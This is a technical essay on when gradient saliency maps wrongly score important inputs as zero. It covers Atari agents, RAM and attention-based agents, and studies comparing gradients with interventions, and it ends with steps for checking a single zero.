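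Many agents receive the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show motion. If a ball travels two columns per frame and we shift it five columns further ahead in the newest frame only, it appears to have jumped seven columns. Shifting it in all four frames changes its position but not its speed. An agent may respond very differently to these two changes, so anyone who claims that the ball's position doesn't matter should specify which change they tested.

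### Gradient maps of Atari agents

Gradient maps were the main saliency tool for Atari agents until Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, proposed blurring parts of the picture instead. They considered gradient maps generally poor and illustrated this with a side-by-side comparison. They explained that a gradient can point towards pictures the game would never show.

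In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) also found plain gradients too noisy to be very useful in Breakout and Seaquest. They preferred guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the gradients at an inner layer. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, Grad-CAM's maps left out both the oxygen bar and the divers the submarine had collected. These omissions could be false zeros, since a submarine that runs out of oxygen is lost. But Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't change the oxygen bar to see whether the agent responded.

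*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three relied on gradient maps, although 21 of the 46 did.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on A2C agents, using versions of the games whose state they could change directly. When they moved an enemy, the game drew a normal picture with the enemy in its new place. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent watches for nearby threats. To test this, they moved the enemies closer and farther away and measured the saliency at each distance. With gradient maps, the slope relating saliency to distance was exactly zero for all five enemies.

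A slope of exactly zero for every enemy suggests that the gradient scores didn't vary at all, perhaps because they were all zero. The published results count against the claim about distance, but they don't show that the enemies had false zeros, because they don't include the scores or the effect of each move on the agent's outputs.

Atrey and colleagues found clearer evidence that the displayed score in Amidar influenced the agent's play. They altered the score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or resetting it to zero every few steps, and the agent collected different amounts of reward as a result. For gradient maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.15 to 0.29. Even when a gradient map highlights an input, the brightness of the highlight may be a poor guide to how much a particular change to that input will affect the game.

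### Maps made by blurring or covering

Greydanus and colleagues introduced a method that blurs a small region of the current frame, runs the network again, and records half the squared change in the action logits. They found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. With one blur every five pixels in each direction, an 80-by-80-pixel frame takes 256 runs. Squaring makes weak effects hard to see, since a region with a tenth of another's effect gets a hundredth of its score.

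Their best-known example is an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the blur map highlighted the agent's own paddle but not the ball. After the agent played its winning shot, the map highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent and barely needed to look at the ball before the shot.

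That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. The agent had an LSTM, and the method blurred only the current frame, so the agent could have been using its memory of where the ball had been. Blurring also leaves the centre of the ball in the same place, so the agent could still have located it in the blurred frame. In the example with the average column, replacing a brightness of 1 at column 5 with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at columns 3 to 7 leaves the output at 5. The blur map would give the ball a score of zero, although moving it one column changes the output by 1. Moving the ball in the current frame, and then in the preceding frames too, would distinguish these explanations.

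Greydanus and colleagues examined the agent's memory by shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. They warn that the policy might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

A change this small is also close to a gradient test. The one-bit unit from the previous section stores a value of about 0.96. Shrinking this by 1% gives 0.95, and one step later the unit is back within 0.002 of its original value. Flipping the stored bit would change the value by 1.92. The 1% test can therefore give a low score to memory that the agent uses, because the memory recovers from small changes.

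In one experiment with a known answer, they trained agents to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen whose brightness revealed the expert's move. The blur maps highlighted these hints for agents that had learned from them, but not for agents trained with random hints. Maier and colleagues point out that the 2018 experimenters verified their maps only in this case, using an important feature they had inserted themselves. Because the hints stayed in fixed places and differed only in brightness, the test also doesn't show whether the maps can detect when an object's position matters.

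Perturbation maps changed inconsistently when objects moved. In Breakout, a bright spot at a gap in the bricks had suggested that the agent aims at such tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Mirroring the picture didn't produce a mirrored map either. These results count against a general strategy of aiming at tunnels, but the maps may still have been accurate, because an agent can learn to use tunnels on only one side. Huber and colleagues similarly object that when a claim based on a map fails, either the map or its interpretation may be wrong.

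To avoid relying on human interpretation, they compared five perturbation methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 game states from each. They didn't include plain gradients. First, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Randomizing only the output layer changed the blur maps little, even though that layer determines the action values, because the blur method combines the changes in all the actions' outputs. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the learned weights.

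The second test started with a fully black or random picture and restored 84 pixels at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. If a map ranks the pixels well, the output should recover quickly. For Ms. Pac-Man with a black starting picture, the results included these (higher is better):

| Method | Recovery of the action value | Recovery of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Covering squares with black | 3.08 | 1.23 |
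| SARFA, which isolates the chosen action | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| RISE, which uses random masks | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The results varied widely between game states, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the 3.08 in the first row. They also depended on the replacement colour. Covering squares with grey instead of black reduced the 3.08 to 0.32, which is worse than random scores. But when the test started from a random picture, grey squares gave 2.98, black squares 0.54 and random scores 0.85.

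Black squares also give a score of zero to any patch that is already black, because covering it doesn't change the picture. This happens even if an enemy appearing there would change the agent's action. A black baseline in integrated gradients has a similar effect.

### Recolouring the bricks

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) combines saliency maps with tests of behaviour. It tracks how the importance of each object changes during training, mainly using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and repeats key results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

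In Breakout, DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the two DQN methods lost almost all their reward at times during training, but A2C and PPO were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four. The gradient maps also showed that the DQN methods relied heavily on the bricks, so in this case the maps correctly identified a weakness.

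However, this test suits gradient maps particularly well. The agents saw the game in shades of grey, so a new colour changed the bricks' brightness but not their positions. A2C and PPO may still have relied on which bricks remained, which recolouring can't reveal. The gradient maps also described the network's last hidden layer, not an action, so they could include information that didn't influence the agent's choice.

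Beylier and colleagues tested the role of particular objects in their own version of Pong, where some agents played with a second ball that earned them nothing. When an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one to which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigned more relevance. For agents trained with the unrewarded ball, LRP still assigned that ball some relevance, and the agents sometimes played it. Gradient maps showed the same ball as more important, but the difference was less distinct than with LRP.

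In this game, over 60% of the saliency in the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps fell on the background. The study treats this as noise and as a reason to prefer LRP. Some of this background saliency may be accurate, since the correct gradients in the example with the average column are zero at the ball and largest far from it. Like the POPGym Arcade study's measure of past frames, these figures are shares of a total, so they don't show how strong the gradients were.

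### Agents that pass on only positions

For some agents, the gradient is exactly zero at every pixel. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) trained agents that divide the screen into small overlapping patches and select the few most important ones. Each patch distributes a total attention weight of 1 among all the patches, which are then ranked by the total weight they receive. A small network, the controller, receives the positions of the top patches, but not their pixels, and chooses an action.

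In ordinary top-*k* selection, the selected values still reach the output and carry a gradient, but here the controller receives only the positions of the selected patches. Suppose there are three patches, at columns 30, 50 and 70, with vote totals of 1.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent selects two. The controller steers by the average column minus 40, so with columns 30 and 50 it goes straight. Making any pixel slightly brighter changes the totals a little but not the ranking, so the steering stays exactly the same. If we erase the patch at column 50 and its total drops to 0.1, the agent selects column 70 instead, the average rises to 50, and the steering jumps from 0 to 10.

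Tang and colleagues could use such a design because they trained the agents by evolution, which needs no gradients. It tries variations of the network and keeps the successful ones. With fewer than 4,000 parameters, the agents scored 914 in a car-racing game, where 900 counts as solving the task, and 1,125 in a game of dodging fireballs, where the threshold is 750. An agent can therefore play well from the screen even though a gradient map of its actions would be blank.

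They present the selected patches as a direct explanation of what the agent uses. In the racing game, these were mostly at the edges of the road. But the unselected patches also matter, because they affect the ranking that determines the selection. Changing one of them can alter the ranking or bring that patch itself into the selection, as when a new fireball appears. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, a 2025 follow-up, replaces the square patches with regions that resemble objects, which reduces the number of candidates.

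The vote totals do have gradients with respect to the pixels, so we can make a saliency map for them instead of for the action. We map the gap between the totals of the last selected patch and the first unselected one, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 in the example. This map shows which pixels could most easily change the selection. We still have to run the controller to find out whether the new selection would change the action.

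### Reading the console's memory

A RAM agent receives the 128 bytes of the Atari's working memory instead of the picture. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) trained DQN agents this way, dividing each byte by 256 so that all inputs lay between 0 and 1. Their larger network had four hidden layers of 128 units. Its best average score was higher than a screen agent's score in Seaquest (2,805 against 1,808) but lower in Breakout (178 against 213).

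Sygnowski and Michalewski looked for the important bytes by examining the weights in the network's first layer, and picked out bytes from roughly 95 to 105 in Breakout and 90 to 105 in Seaquest. A large weight shows that a byte strongly affects a unit in the first layer, but the unit may be off or later layers may cancel its effect. They also concluded that their agents did not take into account the counters for oxygen and divers in Seaquest. They didn't report gradients or tests that changed individual bytes, and none of the studies discussed here has measured false zeros in a RAM agent.

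An agent's network treats every byte of console memory as an ordinary number, so it has a gradient for each one. Whether that gradient is informative probably depends on what the game stores there. If a byte holds an object's column, the values between 100 and 110 are the columns in between. If it holds a code, such as 1 for a shark, 2 for a submarine and 3 for a diver, then 1.5 has no meaning and the network is never trained on it.

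Suppose a column *x* contributes 0.1 × ReLU(*x* − 60) to an action value, and a code *c* contributes 4 × ReLU(*c* − 1.5) − 8 × ReLU(*c* − 2.5).

| Byte | Change | Gradient estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 100 to 110 | +1 | +1 |
| Column | 100 to 40 | −6 | −4 |
| Code | 1 to 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Code | 2 to 3 | +4 | 0 |

The column's gradient overestimates the effect of the larger move but has the right sign. The code's gradient is falsely zero at 1, and at 2 it predicts a large effect where there is none. A column's gradient can also be falsely zero, as at *x* = 50, where its ReLU is off. But nearby columns usually require similar actions, while neighbouring codes may be unrelated.

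Dividing by 256 makes small codes harder to distinguish. To change an action value by 2 between codes 1 and 2, the network needs an average slope of 512 with respect to the scaled input. If a game stores the number of rescued divers as a plain count from 0 to 6, the scaled input varies by only 0.023, and the agent may never learn to use the count. If it doesn't, a saliency score near zero would be correct.

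Games also pack several yes-or-no flags into one byte. For example, the byte 01000001 equals 65. Switching on its first bit raises it to 193, and switching off its last bit lowers it to 64. Any estimate from the byte's single gradient will therefore make the first flag look 128 times as important as the last, whatever the two flags mean. Giving the network eight separate inputs would fix this but would require training a new agent.

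For an existing agent, we can test every value of each byte. Changing one byte at a time takes 128 × 255 = 32,640 runs per game state, or about two billion multiplications for the larger network, which a modern processor can do in about a second. Many of those values never occur in the game, so it makes sense to test only values seen in recorded play. Some bytes also have to change together, for example if the game keeps two copies of a position.

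The same byte can have a gradient in a RAM agent but not in a screen agent. If a screen agent played on the differentiable console that Maier and colleagues built, the gradient from its action to a sprite's column would have to pass through the picture, and it would stop where the console places the sprite, as it did in the Space Invaders joystick test. A RAM agent reads the column directly, so its gradient doesn't have to pass through that step.

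## How often gradients miss inputs that matter

The Atari studies don't show how common false zeros are. To measure that, researchers would have to choose a set of inputs, intervene on each one, and decide how large an effect makes an input important and how small a gradient score counts as near zero. The miss rate is then the share of important inputs with near-zero scores.

Suppose interventions show that 50 of a network's 1,000 inputs matter, and the gradient gives near-zero scores to 900 inputs, including 10 of those 50. The miss rate is then 10 out of 50, or 20%, even though only 10 of the 900 near-zero scores, or about 1.1%, are wrong. Someone judging whether a single dark pixel in a saliency map matters needs the second figure.

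Most studies report something else, often a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the inputs by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by intervention, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. If the gradient ranking puts the most important of 20 inputs last but orders the other 19 perfectly, the correlation is still 0.71. If only five of the 20 matter, and the gradient ranking places those five correctly but reverses the 15 negligible ones, the correlation is only 0.16, although the gradient has missed none of the inputs that matter.

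Other studies delete the highest-scoring inputs and measure how far the output falls. This tests the high scores, but an input with a false zero stays in place, so the error affects the result only if a better ranking would have made the output fall further. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses deletion, insertion and correlations with the effects of perturbations, among other measures, none of which counts false zeros.

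### Studies in which gradients did badly

Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, argue that sensitivity and importance are different, and report experiments in which gradients did not reliably find the important features. Later studies measured this gap, but their results need careful reading.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Donald Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each transformer had 20 components, 16 of them attention heads. For each component, Ye measured the gradient of the model's error with respect to the component's weights, and the loss of accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. These gradients score components rather than inputs, but people use them in a similar way, to decide which components a network can do without.

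The rank correlation between the gradient and effect measures averaged 0.72 for reversing. For sorting, it averaged 0.27 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 over ten training runs. Ye calls a component a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places lower by gradient than by effect. In the sorting models, 31 of 160 attention heads (19%) were hidden heroes.

Two unrelated rankings of 20 components would put about 26% of them at least six places too low, so that figure can't be read directly as a miss rate. Hidden heroes also don't need to have tiny gradients. More than half of the 31 were in the last layer, where the average gradient was still 30% of the average in the layer with the largest gradients. Few of these components would look black on a saliency map, even though they ranked too low.

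Ye also found components with large gradients and small effects. Removing one of these from a sorting model lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The paper's claimed 14-fold difference compares the whole group with one average member, so part of it reflects the size of the group. These components could compensate for one another, like the redundant inputs discussed earlier. Their large gradients were a better guide to their joint importance than removing them one at a time.

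Plain gradients did no better than chance in a study of cancer data. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, trained a classifier to recognise 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes, with an accuracy of 93.1%. For each type, Grundy replaced the ten genes that a method ranked highest and measured how far the classification margin fell:

| Ranking | Fall in the margin (logits) |
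|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity of the gene | 17.1 |
| Plain saliency | less than 1 |
| Random genes with matched activity | less than 1 |

However, false zeros can't explain this result. Gradient times input uses the same gradients as plain saliency, so the important genes it found must have had gradients above zero. The units are a more likely cause. An input with a larger gradient can contribute less to the output, as with the two investments described earlier, so plain saliency may have picked genes that were barely active. The ranking by average activity supports this explanation, since it didn't use the network and still did far better than saliency.

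In *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) studied models that predict how well short RNA molecules switch off a gene. When they transferred models between data sets, they found that in some cases changing the letters in the RNA sequence with the highest saliency affected the output less than changing random ones. They recommend running this comparison before using a saliency map to design a molecule.

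In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using features of GPT-2's internal state. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents that state as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. After computing attributions for the probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

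The rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for a version of gradient times input. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that their attributions identify the inputs that matter.

The gradients are less clearly the cause of the low correlations, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions change GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a linear probe, whose gradient is the same everywhere, so gradient times input describes it exactly. The correlation was still only 0.26, and saturation and curvature in the probe can't have caused that low value.

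Their second test is more relevant to missing evidence. When they added an opinion to a neutral sentence, the attributions distinguished the changed features from random other features fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only opinion word, the score was about 0.51. They suggest that a deletion makes many changes, each too small to detect.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) learns a ranking of a language model's components over many training steps instead of relying on a single gradient. Each step keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, partly or wholly replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the kept components better preserve the model's original answer. After one step, the components' scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Later steps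 recompute the gradients with different mixtures of original and replacement values.

On a public benchmark for finding circuits, this method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The size of the lead is a poor measure of how many fewer components the method misses, because a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour exactly at every size would score only about 1. A circuit scores higher if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example because it leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer, even though those components matter too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, and they propose a second measure. Their method also beat interventions on one component at a time, so some of its advantage comes from considering components together.

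### Studies in which gradients did well

The clearest tests use networks trained to follow a rule the experimenters chose. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar built artificial image tasks for this purpose and found significant limitations in existing saliency methods. In language models, however, tests of this kind have produced some of the best evidence in favor of gradient-based saliency.

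Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input listed ten facts, and the hidden rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of them. For example, a rule might depend on whether oversight is low, whether logging is off and whether the estimated risk is above 70.

Another language model then received ten inputs with the trained model's decisions, and had to work out the rule and predict further decisions. In some trials it also received the output of one interpretability tool. The gradient tool measured how the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits responded to each field's word vectors. For models trained only on decisions, without explanations, the results included these:

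| Extra information | Correct predictions | Fields identified (F1) | Fields identified, four-field rules (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 34.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% | 38.0% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% | 48.3% |
| RelP, a modified gradient | 79.7% | 78.4% | 56.7% |

The F1 score penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. Gradients improved F1 by 12 points overall and by 14 for the hardest rules. Predictions improved less, partly because knowing that risk matters doesn't reveal that the threshold is 70. A search through possible decision trees also predicted 77.1% of decisions correctly, without access to the model's internals.

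Zhong and colleagues also tested the scores directly, without a language model to interpret them. A randomly chosen field from the rule had a higher gradient score than a randomly chosen field outside it more than 79% of the time. For sparse autoencoder features, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. The gradients carry information about which fields matter, but they still rank up to about a fifth of these pairs in the wrong order.

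Gradients can work for rules made of thresholds and categories because the trained model computes its answer with mostly smooth steps. It may have learned a gradual version of each threshold. The rule-finding model also received gradients for ten inputs, so a field with a small gradient in one input could stand out in another.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make the stronger claim that a forecasting model's gradients reveal what causes what in the data. They trained transformers on artificial time series in which each variable depended on about three past values. They scored every past value with a form of gradient times input, averaged the absolute scores over many samples, and took the highest-scoring values as the causes. This method matched or outperformed standard ways of finding causes in time series, including when effects were nonlinear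 or took a long time to appear. It did worse when hidden variables influenced the data.

They also compared the scores with interventions by shifting each input by one standard deviation and measuring the average effect on the forecast. The effects and the scores were highly correlated. The match was closer for linear data, where the transformer had learned the structure better, than for nonlinear data.

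Averaging the squared gradient over samples can detect a dependence that the gradient at a single sample misses. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) from earlier rises until *x* = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at *x* = 2 is zero. But if *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the average squared gradient is 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average squared gradient is zero exactly when a past value is not a direct cause. As in *Null importance*, the proof doesn't cover functions with jumps.

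An average also measures something more general than a saliency map does. It can show that the previous day's temperature matters to a forecasting model, but not whether it mattered to this morning's forecast.

*Specialist Mediators* (2026) comes closer to reporting a miss rate. In one experiment, the researchers planted a known set of components and tested whether several methods could find it. Each method selected as many components as the planted set contained. For a ranking weighted by gradients, the overlap (the number of components in both the planted and selected sets, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.70, 0.80 and 0.74 in three settings. The ranking therefore selected roughly 82% to 89% of the planted components and left out the other 11% to 18%, though a component just below the cut-off may have had a substantial score.

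### What separates the cases

The size of the intervention probably explains part of the difference. For example, the function 1 − exp(−5*x*) has a gradient of 0.41 at *x* = 0.5. Lowering *x* by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.053, and the gradient predicts 0.041, about three-quarters of the true effect. Lowering *x* to 0 lowers the output by 0.918, but the gradient predicts 0.205, less than a quarter. The gradient of a smooth function always matches the effects of small enough interventions, so the good match in the time-series study mainly shows that the forecasts were close to linear over about one standard deviation.

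The scale of the inputs also matters. Wang and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same spread, so that a one-unit change was comparable across variables. In the cancer data, plain saliency picked genes that made little difference when Grundy replaced them, while methods that also accounted for the size of the change did well.

The studies also measured different outputs. *Pando* used the difference between two logits, and the forecasts were plain numbers, so neither output passed through a saturated softmax. Ye used a yes-or-no measure of whether the model got an entire list right. A component can make the model less certain of every number in the list without changing that result, or it can change the result by slightly shifting one close decision.

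Finally, both successful studies of inputs averaged gradients over several examples. If an input gets a false zero because the function is flat at one example, the average can still be nonzero because the function slopes at others. The average would still be zero for an input that affects the output only through a step such as rounding or argmax.

These explanations fit the results, but none of the studies varied one condition at a time. A direct test would shift a single network's inputs by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations and measure the miss rate for each size, separately for logits and probabilities.

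### False alarms

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used four image benchmarks to test the assumption that large gradients mark the features that distinguish one class from another. If that assumption fails for a high-scoring pixel, the pixel is a false alarm, meaning an input that scores high but hardly matters. Finding false alarms doesn't show whether any low-scoring pixel mattered. A method can produce many false alarms without giving a zero to any input that matters, for instance by giving every pixel a high score.

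When a list has a fixed length, such as a top ten, each unimportant gene on it displaces another gene, which may be important. The displaced gene may still have a high score, so its absence from the list does not show that it was falsely scored as zero.

A network can also learn relationships that don't hold in the world. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) tried to identify which quantities observed by a simulated robot respond to its actions. They trained a network to predict the next observation and selected quantities using its gradients with respect to the actions. About half of the selected quantities were distractors, such as signals that imitated the real ones. The gradients may have described the network correctly, since it could have learned to link the robot's actions to signals that merely varied along with them. Making the robot act at random and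 testing which quantities responded gave an average F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.44 to 0.50 for the gradients.

### Faults in the yardstick

All these comparisons treat the result of an intervention as the correct answer, but an intervention can give a network inputs unlike those it was trained on. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) describe this problem for masked words in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. If masking a word changes the answer, the word may have mattered, or the model may handle masked text badly. They propose a language model designed to make masking a valid test.

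*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measured how unusual such inputs can be in LIME, a popular method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's perturbed inputs as abnormal, compared with 10.1% of real data held back for testing. When the perturbations preserved the combinations of values found in real data, the detector flagged only 4.2%. Switching between the two kinds of perturbation changed the top-ranked feature in 90% of cases.

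Methods that average gradients along a path have the same problem, as the paths between word vectors showed. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) identifies it in a model whose inputs are genetic variants coded as 0, 1 or 2.

The effect also depends on the replacement value, as it did with grey and black squares in the Atari benchmarks. Setting a feature to zero does nothing if it is already zero, which can inflate the agreement between measured effects and attributions that also give such features low scores. For single sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed found a correlation of 0.35 between estimated Shapley values for a nonlinear probe and effects on GPT-2 when they included inactive features, but only 0.08 when they left them out. A miss rate should therefore count only inputs that the intervention changes.

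Interventions also take a lot of computation. Testing each gene in Grundy's classifier separately would take 60,660 runs per sample, and testing every pair would take about 1.84 billion. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of *n* components takes 2^*n* runs, because the components' combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The 20 components in Ye's transformers would take about a million runs.

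Estimating how many near-zero scores are false takes far fewer runs than testing every input, because a random sample is enough. Suppose none of 300 randomly chosen inputs with near-zero scores turns out to matter. If 1% of such inputs mattered, a sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1%. Among 60,000 genes, about 600 could still matter. AtP\* uses random groups of components for a similar purpose.

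### Checking a single zero

Checking one suspicious zero takes much less work than measuring a miss rate. The first step is to compute the gradients of the logits as well as the gradient of the probability. If the gradient of the probability is near zero but the gradient of the difference between the top two logits isn't, the softmax has saturated.

The gradient of the winning logit can miss an input that would change the network's answer. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 3*x*, and *x* is 0. The network answers "cat", and the gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to *x* is zero, but raising *x* to 1 changes the answer to "dog". Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to every logit can also make a gradient map arbitrary without changing the softmax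 output. Taking the gradient of the difference between the winning logit and that of each plausible rival avoids both problems.

The next step is to change the input by growing amounts, from a tiny nudge to values taken from other real examples, and to watch the logit difference:

| Response | Likely cause of the zero |
|---|---|
| Even a tiny change moves the output in proportion | A stop-gradient, or a calculation outside the library |
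| Nothing happens at first, then the output jumps | Rounding, a threshold, an argmax or a lookup |
| Nothing happens at first, then the output moves steadily | A ReLU that is off |
| The output moves slowly at first, then faster | Saturation, or paths that cancel |
| Nothing happens at any size | No dependence, or a redundant input |

The smallest change to the input shouldn't be so small that rounding hides its effect. Near a logit of 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart, so an effect smaller than that can be lost. Using 64-bit arithmetic helps. Testing both an increase and a decrease in the input is also useful, because a ReLU or a threshold may respond to only one of them.

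If no change to the input, large or small, affects the output, other inputs may be substituting for it. One can test this by replacing it together with its neighbours, other inputs that usually vary with it, and any copies of the same information, such as earlier frames of a game. If replacing the whole group changes the output but replacing only the others doesn't, this input is enough to preserve the output without the rest of the group.

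When the output jumps, or responds to a tiny change despite a zero gradient, one can find the step responsible by computing the gradient of the output with respect to intermediate results, working back from the output towards the input. The step that blocks the gradient lies between the last result with a non-zero gradient and the first with none. In the code, it may be a call to a rounding or argmax function, a conversion to integers, or a comparison. A stop-gradient appears as "detach" in PyTorch and "stop_gradient" in JAX and TensorFlow. One can delete it for the analysis, but testing a rounding step or an argmax still means changing its input until its result changes.
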